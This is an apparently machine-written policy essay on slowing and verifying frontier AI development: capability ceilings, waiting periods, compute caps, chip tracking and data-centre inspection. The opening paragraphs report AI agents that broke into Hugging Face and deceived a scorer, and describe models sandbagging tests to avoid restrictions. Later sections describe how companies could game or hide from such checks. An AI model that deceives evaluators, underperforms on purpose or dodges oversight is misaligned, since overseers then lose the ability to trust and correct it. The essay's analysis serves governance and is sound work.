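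Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Pachocki expects this awareness, and awareness of being in training, to increase as perplexity falls, and expects the main current methods of checking alignment to become less reliable. The agents that broke into Hugging Face knew they were in a test and looked for ways to pass by deceiving the scorer. A ceiling could instead give a model a reason to do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging, if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions.

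Companies would have an even plainer motive to score badly. Today they compete to report good results, but under a ceiling they could lose a product for scoring high. Ivanov gives an extreme example of cheating on perplexity. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a token that sometimes occurs, yet it can be as capable as any other. A company could cheat less obviously by excluding from its training data the kind of text that the regulator uses for the test.

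Testers can try to address both kinds of underperformance by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the test task before scoring it. They show the copy a few hundred problems with correct answers and adjust its weights to make those answers more likely. A model that lacks the skill improves slowly, but one that has been hiding it should improve suddenly, since it only has to stop giving wrong answers. Fine-tuning should also quickly teach Ivanov's model to write the letter Z. It can overstate what the original model could do by teaching the copy something new, but for a safety limit, overestimating capability is better than underestimating it.

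The method has limits. Testers need correct answers to train the model on, and they may not have any for problems that no human can solve. They would also be reluctant to train a model to design pathogens just to measure its ability. For tasks that take an agent several days, collecting hundreds of worked examples would be slow and expensive.

A model may be less likely to sandbag a perplexity test than a benchmark. The tester measures a base model, before post-training has taught it to act as an assistant or pursue goals, and the test text looks like ordinary training text, so the model would have little evidence that it was being tested. This doesn't protect against a company that manipulates the training data. Evaluators with employee-level access, whom Amodei wants to place in every frontier company, could compare the official result with the company's records of the training run and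 ask why a large, expensive model had scored so poorly.

A model that passes honestly may still cross the ceiling later. Ivanov's estimate implies that better methods outside pre-training add about seven points a year to the index at a given perplexity. If existing models gained at that rate, a regulator who wanted one to stay below 160 points for two years would have to refuse any that scored above 146 today. If a model ran only on the developer's servers, the regulator could use a smaller margin and retest it every few months. If the developer had published the weights, the margin would have to cover every improvement anyone might make afterwards.

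## Slowing the development of each next generation

A capability ceiling sets the point where developers have to stop, but they may race to reach it. Their speed increasingly depends on their latest models, which they use to build the next ones. Some proposals would slow development by keeping new models out of AI research for a time. Others would reduce the computation companies have for research.

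### How models help to build their successors

Building a model takes much more than the training run. Researchers think of changes to the network or the training method, write the code, try each change on small models and study the results. Engineers prepare the data and keep thousands of chips working together. An existing model can help with most of this work. It can write and correct code, run experiments overnight, and produce or grade the examples the next model learns from.

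If each model is better at AI development than the last, each new one takes less time to build. Suppose one generation takes 120 days and every new model cuts the time for the next by a fifth. The build times are then 120, 96, 77 and 61 days, and the total never exceeds 600 days however long the series continues. In theory, infinitely many generations would fit in under 20 months. This can't happen in practice, because training runs take time and chips are limited. The gains may also shrink. If the first model saves a fifth, the second a tenth, the third a twentieth and so on, the build time levels off at about 78 days, so development becomes faster but stops accelerating.

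Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, describes three stages. In the first, people do the research with some help from AI. In the second, AI does most of it under supervision. The third is full recursive self-improvement. Parekh places the industry in the second stage. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant, which is closer to the first.

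### How much faster development has become

Anthropic reported that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but this doesn't make research eight times faster. If a researcher spends half her time writing code and AI makes that half eight times faster, she does about 1.8 times as much work overall. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR used several standard economic models to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that each line of code was worth as much as before, and noted that others at METR disagreed.

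Experiments have found smaller effects. METR (2026) found that software developers using AI in early 2025 took 19% longer to complete their tasks. In a later study with newer AI, some of the same developers took about 18% less time, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the real gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

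Even a reliable figure for how much faster individual researchers work wouldn't give the pace of development, since they may have to wait for chips to run their experiments. METR therefore studied the models' results, working with Anthropic's internal data and holding about 15 interviews between August 12 and October 29, 2026. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged overall that progress had been roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

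METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, and that AI raised that pace by some 60%. Staff reported far more for their own work, with users of the most capable internal model feeling about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence.

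Anthropic's published estimates were lower than METR's. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document on abilities and risks that accompanies a model), Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. It gave 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. That figure and METR's 1.9 both compare the index's growth with its earlier pace, but METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. The September minimum is also the bottom of METR's confidence interval, so the estimates don't contradict each other.

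The unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, also make it hard to argue that the speed-up was a single jump. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Whether the speed-up lasts matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed it.

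METR's figure could still be too high. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI may improve faster than elsewhere, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others to go faster.

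Even so, METR's estimate is better evidence than Anthropic had offered before. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey that had too few respondents and badly framed questions. The newer work suggests that AI already speeds up AI development considerably at one company, but it doesn't show that the speed-up will be self-reinforcing. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

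### The waiting period

In his second essay on pacing, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve the next one. He compared it to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* quotes him as saying the wait would prevent the automation loop "from accelerating out of control". A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

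Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Until the wait ends, staff may not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but safety and security teams may use it immediately. Amodei, the company's CEO, describes the wait and its other voluntary steps, such as postponing its next training run, as experiments. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

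The wait gives people time to study a model before it influences its successor. If a model has learned to hide its mistakes, it might write training data that teaches the next model to do the same, or fail to notice the next model hiding mistakes when it checks that model's answers. Fourteen days are enough for standard tests and a short investigation, like the six days that outside researchers spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. But METR needed 78 days at Anthropic just to estimate how much AI was speeding up research. A study that long would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

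### How much a wait slows development

If work on each new model starts only after the wait, then

generations per year = 365 ÷ (build time + waiting period),

with both times in days. The table shows the result for three build times.

| Build time | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 75 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
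| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

A wait of 75 days between generations, the middle of Amodei's range, reduces the number of generations by more than a third if each takes 120 days to build, and by more than two-thirds if each takes 30. It limits development to 4.9 generations a year, however fast building becomes. Anthropic's current 14-day wait allows up to 26, so it would do little to restrain very fast development.

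The table overstates the effect on today's companies, because they don't have to stop work during the wait. Their researchers can begin on the next model with the help of older ones. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, the delay is only

delay = waiting period × (1 − 1 ÷ *s*).

Suppose a team waits 75 days before using a new model that would make its research 1.25 times as fast. In those 75 days with the old model, the team does what would have taken 60 days with the new one, so the wait sets the team back 15 days. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the same wait sets the team back 67.5 days.

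A waiting period therefore slows development only a little while AI is a moderately useful assistant, but a lot once AI does most of the research. This difference is its best feature. People who doubt that AI will ever build its own successors can easily accept a waiting period, since they expect it to delay very little.

METR's findings give a rough idea of what Amodei's proposal would have changed in 2026. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, a second in August or September, and a third in September or October. Under a 75-day wait, the July model could not have helped with capability research until sometime between mid-September and mid-October. By then the second model was finished or nearly finished, and the third was probably well advanced.

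### The AI Futures Project's proposals

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published four tentative options for slowing AI development in the United States. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for slowing development. The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest option and move on to more effective ones that are harder to run.

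The simplest approach is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could require companies to spend all their computation on serving outside customers, which would leave none for training. The group regards the pause as a stopgap and expects two main problems. Companies might produce large amounts of training data in advance, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

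Under the next option, a company could resume training but would have to spend at least 70% of its computation on outside customers and 25% on safety research, which it would have to publish. This would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities. The group assumes in its modelling that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% would. A company that had used 40% of its computation for capability research before the rule would then have the equivalent of 10%, or a quarter as much.

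Publication is meant to discourage companies from using the safety share to improve their products, since a company that did so would pay the whole cost and give its competitors the results. But researchers might also keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, and would then learn less about the models that matter. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the share once the arrangement worked. It would also ban companies from training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data, since an outside firm could otherwise do research for them and call it customer service.

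The group mainly criticizes fixed shares for gaining most of their extra time too early. Time is worth more later, when the risks are greater and more capable models could help with alignment.

Instead of the fixed shares, companies could do AI research using only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This wait would be three to four and a half times as long as Amodei's. At the Epoch index's recent rate of 16.6 points a year, the models doing the research would be about 12 points behind the frontier, compared with 3.4 points under a 75-day wait and 0.6 under Anthropic's 14 days. According to the group's modelling, progress would be faster than under the fixed shares at low capability levels and slower at high ones, which is the better order. The public would also probably get to use each model before it began work on its successors. However, auditors would have the difficult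 task of deciding which activities count as AI research.

The last option is to limit risk directly. Several independent assessors would estimate the probability that a company's work causes a catastrophe in a given period, and the government would set the maximum. In the group's example, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The group supposes that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40%, which works out to roughly 1% per month for each of three companies.

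Those figures are consistent only if the dangerous period stays at 18 months. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together run a 42% risk over that time, but 60% if slower development stretched the period to 30 months. A regulator would have to tighten the monthly limit as development slowed, or companies that took longer would be allowed more total risk.

A limit on risk would reward precautions that don't count under the other options. For example, if companies agreed to use safer methods that needed ten times as much computation, each could count the reduction in its own risk toward the limit. The group considers this the best option if a government does it well. But it warns that companies would lobby the assessors, that a hostile government could use vague estimates to punish a company it disliked, and that companies would have little reason to fund long-term alignment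 research. The estimates would also be very hard to check. American aviation regulators require the chance of catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour, but they have decades of flights to learn from, and there is no similar record of AI takeovers.

### Limits and taxes on research computation

The cap on research computation that Lifland and his colleagues favour would cover more than a cap on a single training run, because it would include small experiments and the AI agents that write and test code. If agents do more of the research, they use up more of the allowance. The cap also doesn't rise when a company buys more chips, as a minimum share does.

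A progressive tax would be less rigid than a cap, because it would let a company with an especially valuable project continue. Suppose a government charges nothing on the first 10^25 FLOP of research in a month, half the cost of the computation between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and five times the cost above that. A university would pay no tax, while a company that used 3 × 10^26 FLOP would pay about 4.5 times as much as it does now, including the tax. But the tax wouldn't guarantee any particular slowdown, and a company that expects enormous profits from being first might pay it. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November.

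Governments could also limit how fast training compute may grow each year. The training compute of frontier models has recently quadrupled each year. If better methods also make each operation three times as useful every year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A law that let training compute no more than double each year would reduce this to sixfold. Effective compute would then double about 2.6 times a year instead of 3.6, a slowdown of 28%.

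METR's findings are a strong argument against relying on a limit to the growth of training compute. Anthropic's development sped up without faster growth in training compute, mostly because AI helped with the research. Suppose the law let training compute only double each year, but AI doubled the pace of research, so that methods improved ninefold a year instead of threefold. Effective compute would then grow eighteenfold a year, faster than it grew with neither the law nor AI's help. A growth limit also needs a fair starting point, because if each company could double only its own largest run, the current leader would have the largest allowance every year.

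### Telling safety research from capability research

Anthropic's 14-day rule rightly exempts safety work. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, using its models to find many of them. If defenders had to wait, they would lose their best tools just when a new model might expose new weaknesses.

But much research improves both safety and capability. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and more useful. An agent that removes errors from training software may close a security hole and make the next training run faster. A company that wanted to use its newest model without waiting could describe a lot of ordinary engineering as safety work, often honestly.

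Regulators could close the loophole by dropping the exemption, but they would also lose the safety research. The AI Futures Project would accept this if exceptions proved too easy to abuse, and suggests a rule under which companies may use computation for safety research only if they publish the results. Alternatively, auditors could estimate how much each safety project had helped capabilities and raise or lower the permitted amount of computation accordingly. But they would be estimating the research's commercial value from inside a company that benefits from a low estimate.

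For a short waiting period, a narrower exemption may be enough. A company could give a named safety team access to the new model and keep it off everyone else's computers until the wait was over. Auditors would then have to judge only that team's work, not every request from thousands of staff. The team would also have to keep what it produced, including code and training data, out of the next model until the same date.

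### When a model assists research

A new model clearly assists research when it designs an experiment or writes training code. Other uses are harder to classify, such as summarising papers for a researcher, or doing the payroll, which could free money to hire more researchers. A law that covered every indirect benefit would bar the company from using the model at all, but one that covered only code would still let the model produce training data, which may matter just as much.

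If Anthropic released a model to the public on the day it finished training, its own researchers would have to wait to use it, but OpenAI's could start at once. A voluntary rule at one company can't prevent this, but a law could by applying the wait to all AI research, no matter who made the model, as the nine-month proposal does.

The law would also have to say when the clock starts. If it started at the end of training, a company could keep the training run going and let its researchers use a copy saved along the way. A better rule would start the clock when the company saved the copy its researchers wanted to use.

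Companies could also avoid the waiting period by improving their models in small steps. If a model had to score five index points higher than the last one to count as significantly more capable, a company could train a series of models that each scored four points higher and never wait. Regulators could close this loophole by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait. The waiting period would then depend on a capability score and have the same measurement problems as a ceiling.

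### Work stored up for later

During a pause or waiting period, companies can collect data, plan experiments and buy chips, and once it ends they can do much of the delayed work in a few weeks. If a company's supply of chips kept doubling every six months, it would have four times as much computation for its first training run after a one-year pause.

The AI Futures Project worries about this most under a long international agreement. If the agreement collapsed, companies could redirect a large stock of computing power to research, which could lead to very fast progress. The public might then face a bigger jump in capability, with less time to respond, than if there had been no agreement. Governments could reduce the danger by limiting chip purchases during a pause, or by letting training resume in stages.

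The problem is smaller for waiting periods of two or three months, since little work can build up before each one ends. But preparation by older models is also what makes such a wait a small burden for companies. If older models could prepare all of the next model's experiments in advance, the wait would delay only the steps that needed the newest model.

### Whether the slowdown would be large enough

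Amodei doesn't claim to want a dramatic slowdown. In his first essay on pacing, he wrote that progress would "still seem fast". AI safety experts told Common Dreams that his plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. Lawmakers who want a ban on superintelligence consider any plan that only slows development insufficient.

The arithmetic supports the critics for the near future. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If each build took 120 days, a company would complete about two waiting periods in that time. If each new model made research 1.25 times as fast as the last, two waits of 75 days would delay development by only about a month. If each new model made research ten times as fast, the delay would be about four and a half months, but by then the feedback would already be very strong.

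Mowshowitz also doubts that Amodei's legislation would be strong enough. He supports mandatory risk reports and outside tests, but can't see how to write requirements that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its own policy. A waiting period looks easier to enforce than a good risk report, because it lasts a set number of days. But if the company decides which models are significantly more capable and which work counts as safety work, it could comply on paper without slowing down much.

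The wait could be a much stronger limit if an agency had the power to extend it. If the agency could hold back a model until its developer had fixed the faults found in testing, the 60 to 90 days would be a minimum, and the total delay would depend on how serious the faults were. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that this would make the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would control it.

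## Checking and enforcing limits through chips and data centres

A company or a government could break any of these limits in secret. Outsiders probably wouldn't notice from the software, because anyone can copy a training program or a file of weights in minutes and keep it on a few disks. Advanced chips are much harder to copy or hide. Most plans for verification, in which an outside party checks that developers are keeping to a limit, therefore start with the hardware.

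Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced processors inside them. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the processors with data, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could currently build a factory for frontier AI chips in secret, because it would be too large and complex.

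Enforcement can be divided into three tasks: bringing new chips under control as they leave the factory, finding existing chips that are hidden, and making sure nobody uses the monitored chips to break the rules. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and has detailed measures for all three tasks.

### Registering and tracking chips

Under the treaty, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data centre. A factory where they couldn't do this would have to stop making AI chips.

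Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would also have to submit a register of its existing clusters, listing the location, type, number and connections of their chips. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, it would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval from the treaty's technical body. Broken chips would stay subject to these controls until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that a company couldn't write off working chips as scrap and take them elsewhere.

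The technical body would normally approve chip sales between member countries and refuse sales to anyone else. Sales of chip-making machines, even between members, would need unanimous approval from the leading countries. Chips are useful for only a few years, but a country that bought a production line and then left the treaty could keep making chips for much longer.

A register shows where a chip should be, and a location check helps to show whether it is there. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the question being sent is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. Inspectors would have to follow up slow or missing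 replies in person.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 such mechanisms by how close they are to being usable, and describes location checks in software as feasible in the near term. It cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that these checks would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The American chip industry's trade group had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said staff at Nvidia, a member of the group, had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's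 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. In early December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

The Chip Security Act would do little to enforce a compute cap. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* described location verification as mandatory, but ZDNet Korea reported that the committee's version did not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off-switch. The Commerce Department could choose on-site inspections instead. These would be "periodic" under the bill, and the blogger Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that anyone who can predict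 an inspection can move the evidence first. The act also covers only the location of chips outside the United States, so an American company could train a model of any size at home without breaking it.

### Concentrating large clusters in monitored sites

The treaty would allow clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s only in declared, monitored sites. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a task together, or are in machines whose connections carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would therefore need monitoring if they were in the same building.

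Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would need to reach every site quickly, and the draft suggests a maximum of 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

Finding undeclared clusters would be much harder. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located the buildings for only about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large, visible sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify the owners of many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

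A small fraction of those would be enough to break the treaty's cap. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes the office of the bill's sponsor as saying that reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so $100 million would buy about 3,200 of them. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in nine days. Smugglers charge more than the list price, so the money may buy fewer chips, but half as many would still need less than three weeks.

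Satellites reliably find only sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, so they would probably miss a smaller cluster. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images missed every site below that size in its sample. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. A government trying to hide a site might be able to conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

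Below that size, enforcement relies on police work. Governments can require owners to report their clusters, examine sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres. They can also pay informants, as the smuggling bill would by giving whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected through their reports. These methods could make a 16-chip limit workable for private owners in a country that wants to enforce it. They would work much less well against a government hiding its own cluster, because it controls the police and the records. Foreign inspectors would then depend on intelligence, whistleblowers and permission to inspect suspicious sites.

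Scher and colleagues therefore mention a staged alternative, in which countries would bring sites with more than 100,000 chips under monitoring within 10 days, those with more than 10,000 over the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This would better suit the inspectors' capacity but give governments more time to hide chips.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inside a declared data centre, inspectors have to distinguish permitted work, such as running an old chatbot, from training a prohibited model. The treaty would let them use tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. The operator would declare what each group of chips was working on, and inspectors could have some of those jobs rerun to see whether the results matched. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

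Permanent inspection has precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide. Governments could start inspecting data centres in the same way without new technology, although it would take a lot of staff.

The accounts would have to be very accurate. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed performs about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If the declared jobs accounted for 90% of that, the remaining 10% would be 10^24 FLOP, enough for a training run at the treaty's cap. The share of peak speed that chips reach can easily vary by more than a tenth from one job to another, so inspectors couldn't rely on counting chips and hours. They would need meters on the chips or some other evidence of what kind of work the chips were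 doing.

Training leaves a recognisable pattern, because the chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. Researchers have trained programs to recognise it from power use, network traffic and the activity of the processors and memory, with 95% accuracy across ten types of neural network. But suppose 100 of the 10,000 jobs at a site are training runs, and such a program is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job. It would find 95 of the training runs and raise 495 false alarms. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has systematically tested such programs on operators who try to disguise their work. Power use alone isn't enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

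### Responding to a breach

A country that discovered a prohibited training run would have to stop it and report it to the technical body, which would decide whether the run could ever resume. Since the chips would be in a limited number of known sites, the authorities could cut the power to a whole site at once. Koopmanschap and Barten regard cutting the power as the most dependable last resort, because it works even if every other safeguard has failed.

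But power cuts work only if someone acts in time. A site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, while an inspector might need 12 hours to get there from the airport. After that, the operator could copy the finished run's weights to another site, and cutting the power would no longer undo the breach. The largest sites would therefore need inspectors on duty around the clock or limits that take effect automatically.

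### Limits built into the chips

Several proposals would build such limits into the hardware or its firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. The table gives their status and cost, based mainly on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and Al Ramiah and colleagues.

| Mechanism | What it can limit | Status | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list of connections | How many chips can train a model together | Only proposed; today's chips have fast links but no such restriction | Probably several years if built into chips |
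| Bandwidth limit | Training spread over many chips | Feasible soon with slower cables; speculative if built into chips | Under a year with cables |
| Metered licence in firmware | Total computation per chip | Published design; Intel already sells a similar way of unlocking chip features | Within a year, on existing chips |
| Metered licence in hardware | The same, with better protection against tampering | No working prototype | Under 1% of the chip's area, plus years of development |
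| Speed limit | FLOP/s, or the speed of each copy of a model | Only proposed; H100s already count their operations | Slower service, or more chips |

An allow-list specifies which other chips a chip may exchange data with at high speed. If a regulator approved groups of 64 H100s, one group would need about 15 months to reach 10^24 FLOP. The owner could still use many groups at once to serve customers, because separate conversations don't need fast links between groups.

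A bandwidth limit slows the connections between groups of chips, whichever chips are used. The US Commerce Department has asked for comments on holding traffic outside an approved group to less than one gigabyte per second. Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters across several groups. With each update to the weights, the groups have to exchange about 800 gigabytes of corrections, which takes 13 minutes at that speed. A training run with a million updates would spend 25 years on these exchanges. An answer to a customer is a few kilobytes of text, so the limit would hardly affect inference.

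A bandwidth limit becomes less effective as developers find ways to train with less communication. It could also hinder legitimate supercomputing, and nobody has published an analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training without affecting other work.

A metered licence gives each chip a fixed allowance of computation. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down (to 1% of normal speed in one design) until the owner enters a new code signed by the regulator. Staff can bring the code on a disk, so the system also works in data centres with no internet connection. If each chip in a cluster of 1,000 H100s had an allowance of 10^20 FLOP, the cluster would run for about three days and perform 10^23 FLOP. To reach 10^24, each chip would need ten allowances, and the regulator could ask questions before issuing each one.

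But this meter doesn't distinguish between answering a customer's question and training a model. James Petrie and colleagues have proposed a more elaborate system that would seal a second processor into a tamper-proof case with each AI chip. The processor would attach a record to every intermediate result, showing how much computation had gone into it, and pass the record on to the next chip. Together, the records would show the total computation behind one model, even if thousands of chips had contributed. This total is very close to what a compute cap limits, but the system doesn't exist yet, and its designers expect early versions to compromise on security.

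A speed limit could restrict either how many operations a chip performs per second or how quickly it reads from memory. Limiting the reading speed could hold each copy of a model near human speed. To produce a token, the chips have to read nearly all the model's weights, which take up 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. Producing seven tokens per second therefore requires reading about 1,400 gigabytes per second. One reading can serve many customers at once, so a company could still answer many people, but each answer would arrive slowly. The company could also get around the limit by spreading the model over more chips, unless an allow-list prevented that.

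A limit on operations would be more expensive, because a company whose chips ran at a tenth of their normal speed would need ten times as many to do the same work. The treaty would permit both kinds of speed limit, but mainly to help inspectors tell inference from training.

Estimates of when secure versions could be ready vary, even between papers that cite the same 2024 study by Onni Aarne and colleagues. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips have the new features. Scher and colleagues take their figure of two to five years from the study, for a version that could withstand governments that would try to break it but fear being caught. They think engineers could add the features to existing chips in one or two years if authorities already knew where the chips were.

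Any version would be secure enough if tampering cost a company more than obeying the rules, and if tampering by a government left traces that inspectors would find. A government with a specialised laboratory could alter a few chips, but altering thousands one at a time would be impractical. A weakness that someone introduced during manufacture would be more serious, because it could affect every chip of that type.

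### Which limits hardware can check

Hardware is best suited to checking a compute cap, because chips can count operations. It can also check how many chips are working together. Running speed is harder to check, since the chips' meters show how fast each chip works but not which chips belong to one system. Under Aguirre's definition, inspectors would also need a record of the messages that passed between agents.

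Hardware could help to enforce a capability ceiling by confirming that the model a company runs is the one that testers scored, although no meter on a chip can measure capability itself. Many processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the chip's owner can't read or change. Software in that area can sign a statement that a certain model produced a certain test result. Chips such as the H100 have this feature, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the feature did not yet work for jobs spread over several AI chips, and frontier models need many.

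The purpose of a workload is hardest to check. A company could use the same model to explain a contract to a customer and to improve the training method for the model's successor. The weights, chips and arithmetic can be the same in both cases, and only the text differs. Meters could measure a company's total computation, but they could not show that 70% of it went to outside customers, as one of the AI Futures Project's proposals requires. They also could not show that nobody was using a new model for capability research during Amodei's waiting period. Someone, perhaps an evaluator working inside the company, would have to read its records.

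Scher and colleagues also think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. This is one reason they want a treaty before models can do AI research by themselves. Once models can, inspectors would have to monitor what every copy was being used for.

### What inspectors would see

Before a monitored training run, the treaty's inspectors would check code and data that are among a company's most valuable secrets, and the data may contain medical or banking records. Inspectors would therefore work under supervision, with a log of everything they opened, and couldn't take data or storage devices away. Companies would still have to trust the technical body to protect any copies of their models it requested.

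Yonadav Shavit has proposed a way to check a training run while revealing less. During the run, the chips regularly save a copy of the weights and send inspectors a hash of it, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. If anyone changes the file, the hash no longer matches, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Later, the inspectors choose some stretches of the run at random. The company loads the saved weights and the training data for each stretch onto a computer that both sides trust, and the weights never have to leave it. That computer repeats the calculation and checks that it produces the next hash, allowing for the small differences that the chips' arithmetic normally causes.

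Inspectors don't need to repeat much of the run. If it has 1,000 stretches and the company has lied about 50 of them, repeating 60 at random gives inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50. However, the method can only show whether a company has described a declared run truthfully. An undeclared run produces no hashes, so inspectors would still have to account for all the chips' time. The details also need more research before a treaty could rely on the method.

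Military and intelligence agencies are unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres, so the treaty would let these sites rely more on automatic monitoring and less on physical access. Other countries might see this as a loophole, since secret military projects are among the things they would most want to rule out.

### Chips already sold

Built-in limits would not affect the millions of chips already in use until engineers modified them. A critic could say that the plan comes too late, because a government could keep its old chips. Supporters reply that the problem shrinks with time, because AI chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, and nobody can secretly replace them if every new chip goes to a monitored site.

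This is a good reply over ten years but not over two. A cluster of 10,000 old H100s could complete a prohibited run in three days, so someone could break the treaty with one undiscovered cluster even if inspectors controlled 99% of all chips. For the first few years, the treaty would have to rely mainly on searches, inspections and switching chips off. Owners who lost the use of their chips might also be owed compensation, which the US Constitution requires when the government takes private property for public use.

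### Privacy

Regulators can sometimes check for large training runs without inspecting customers' work. Cloud companies already keep billing records of how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much data passes between those chips. A regulator could start with these records and ask for more only when a customer approached a threshold.

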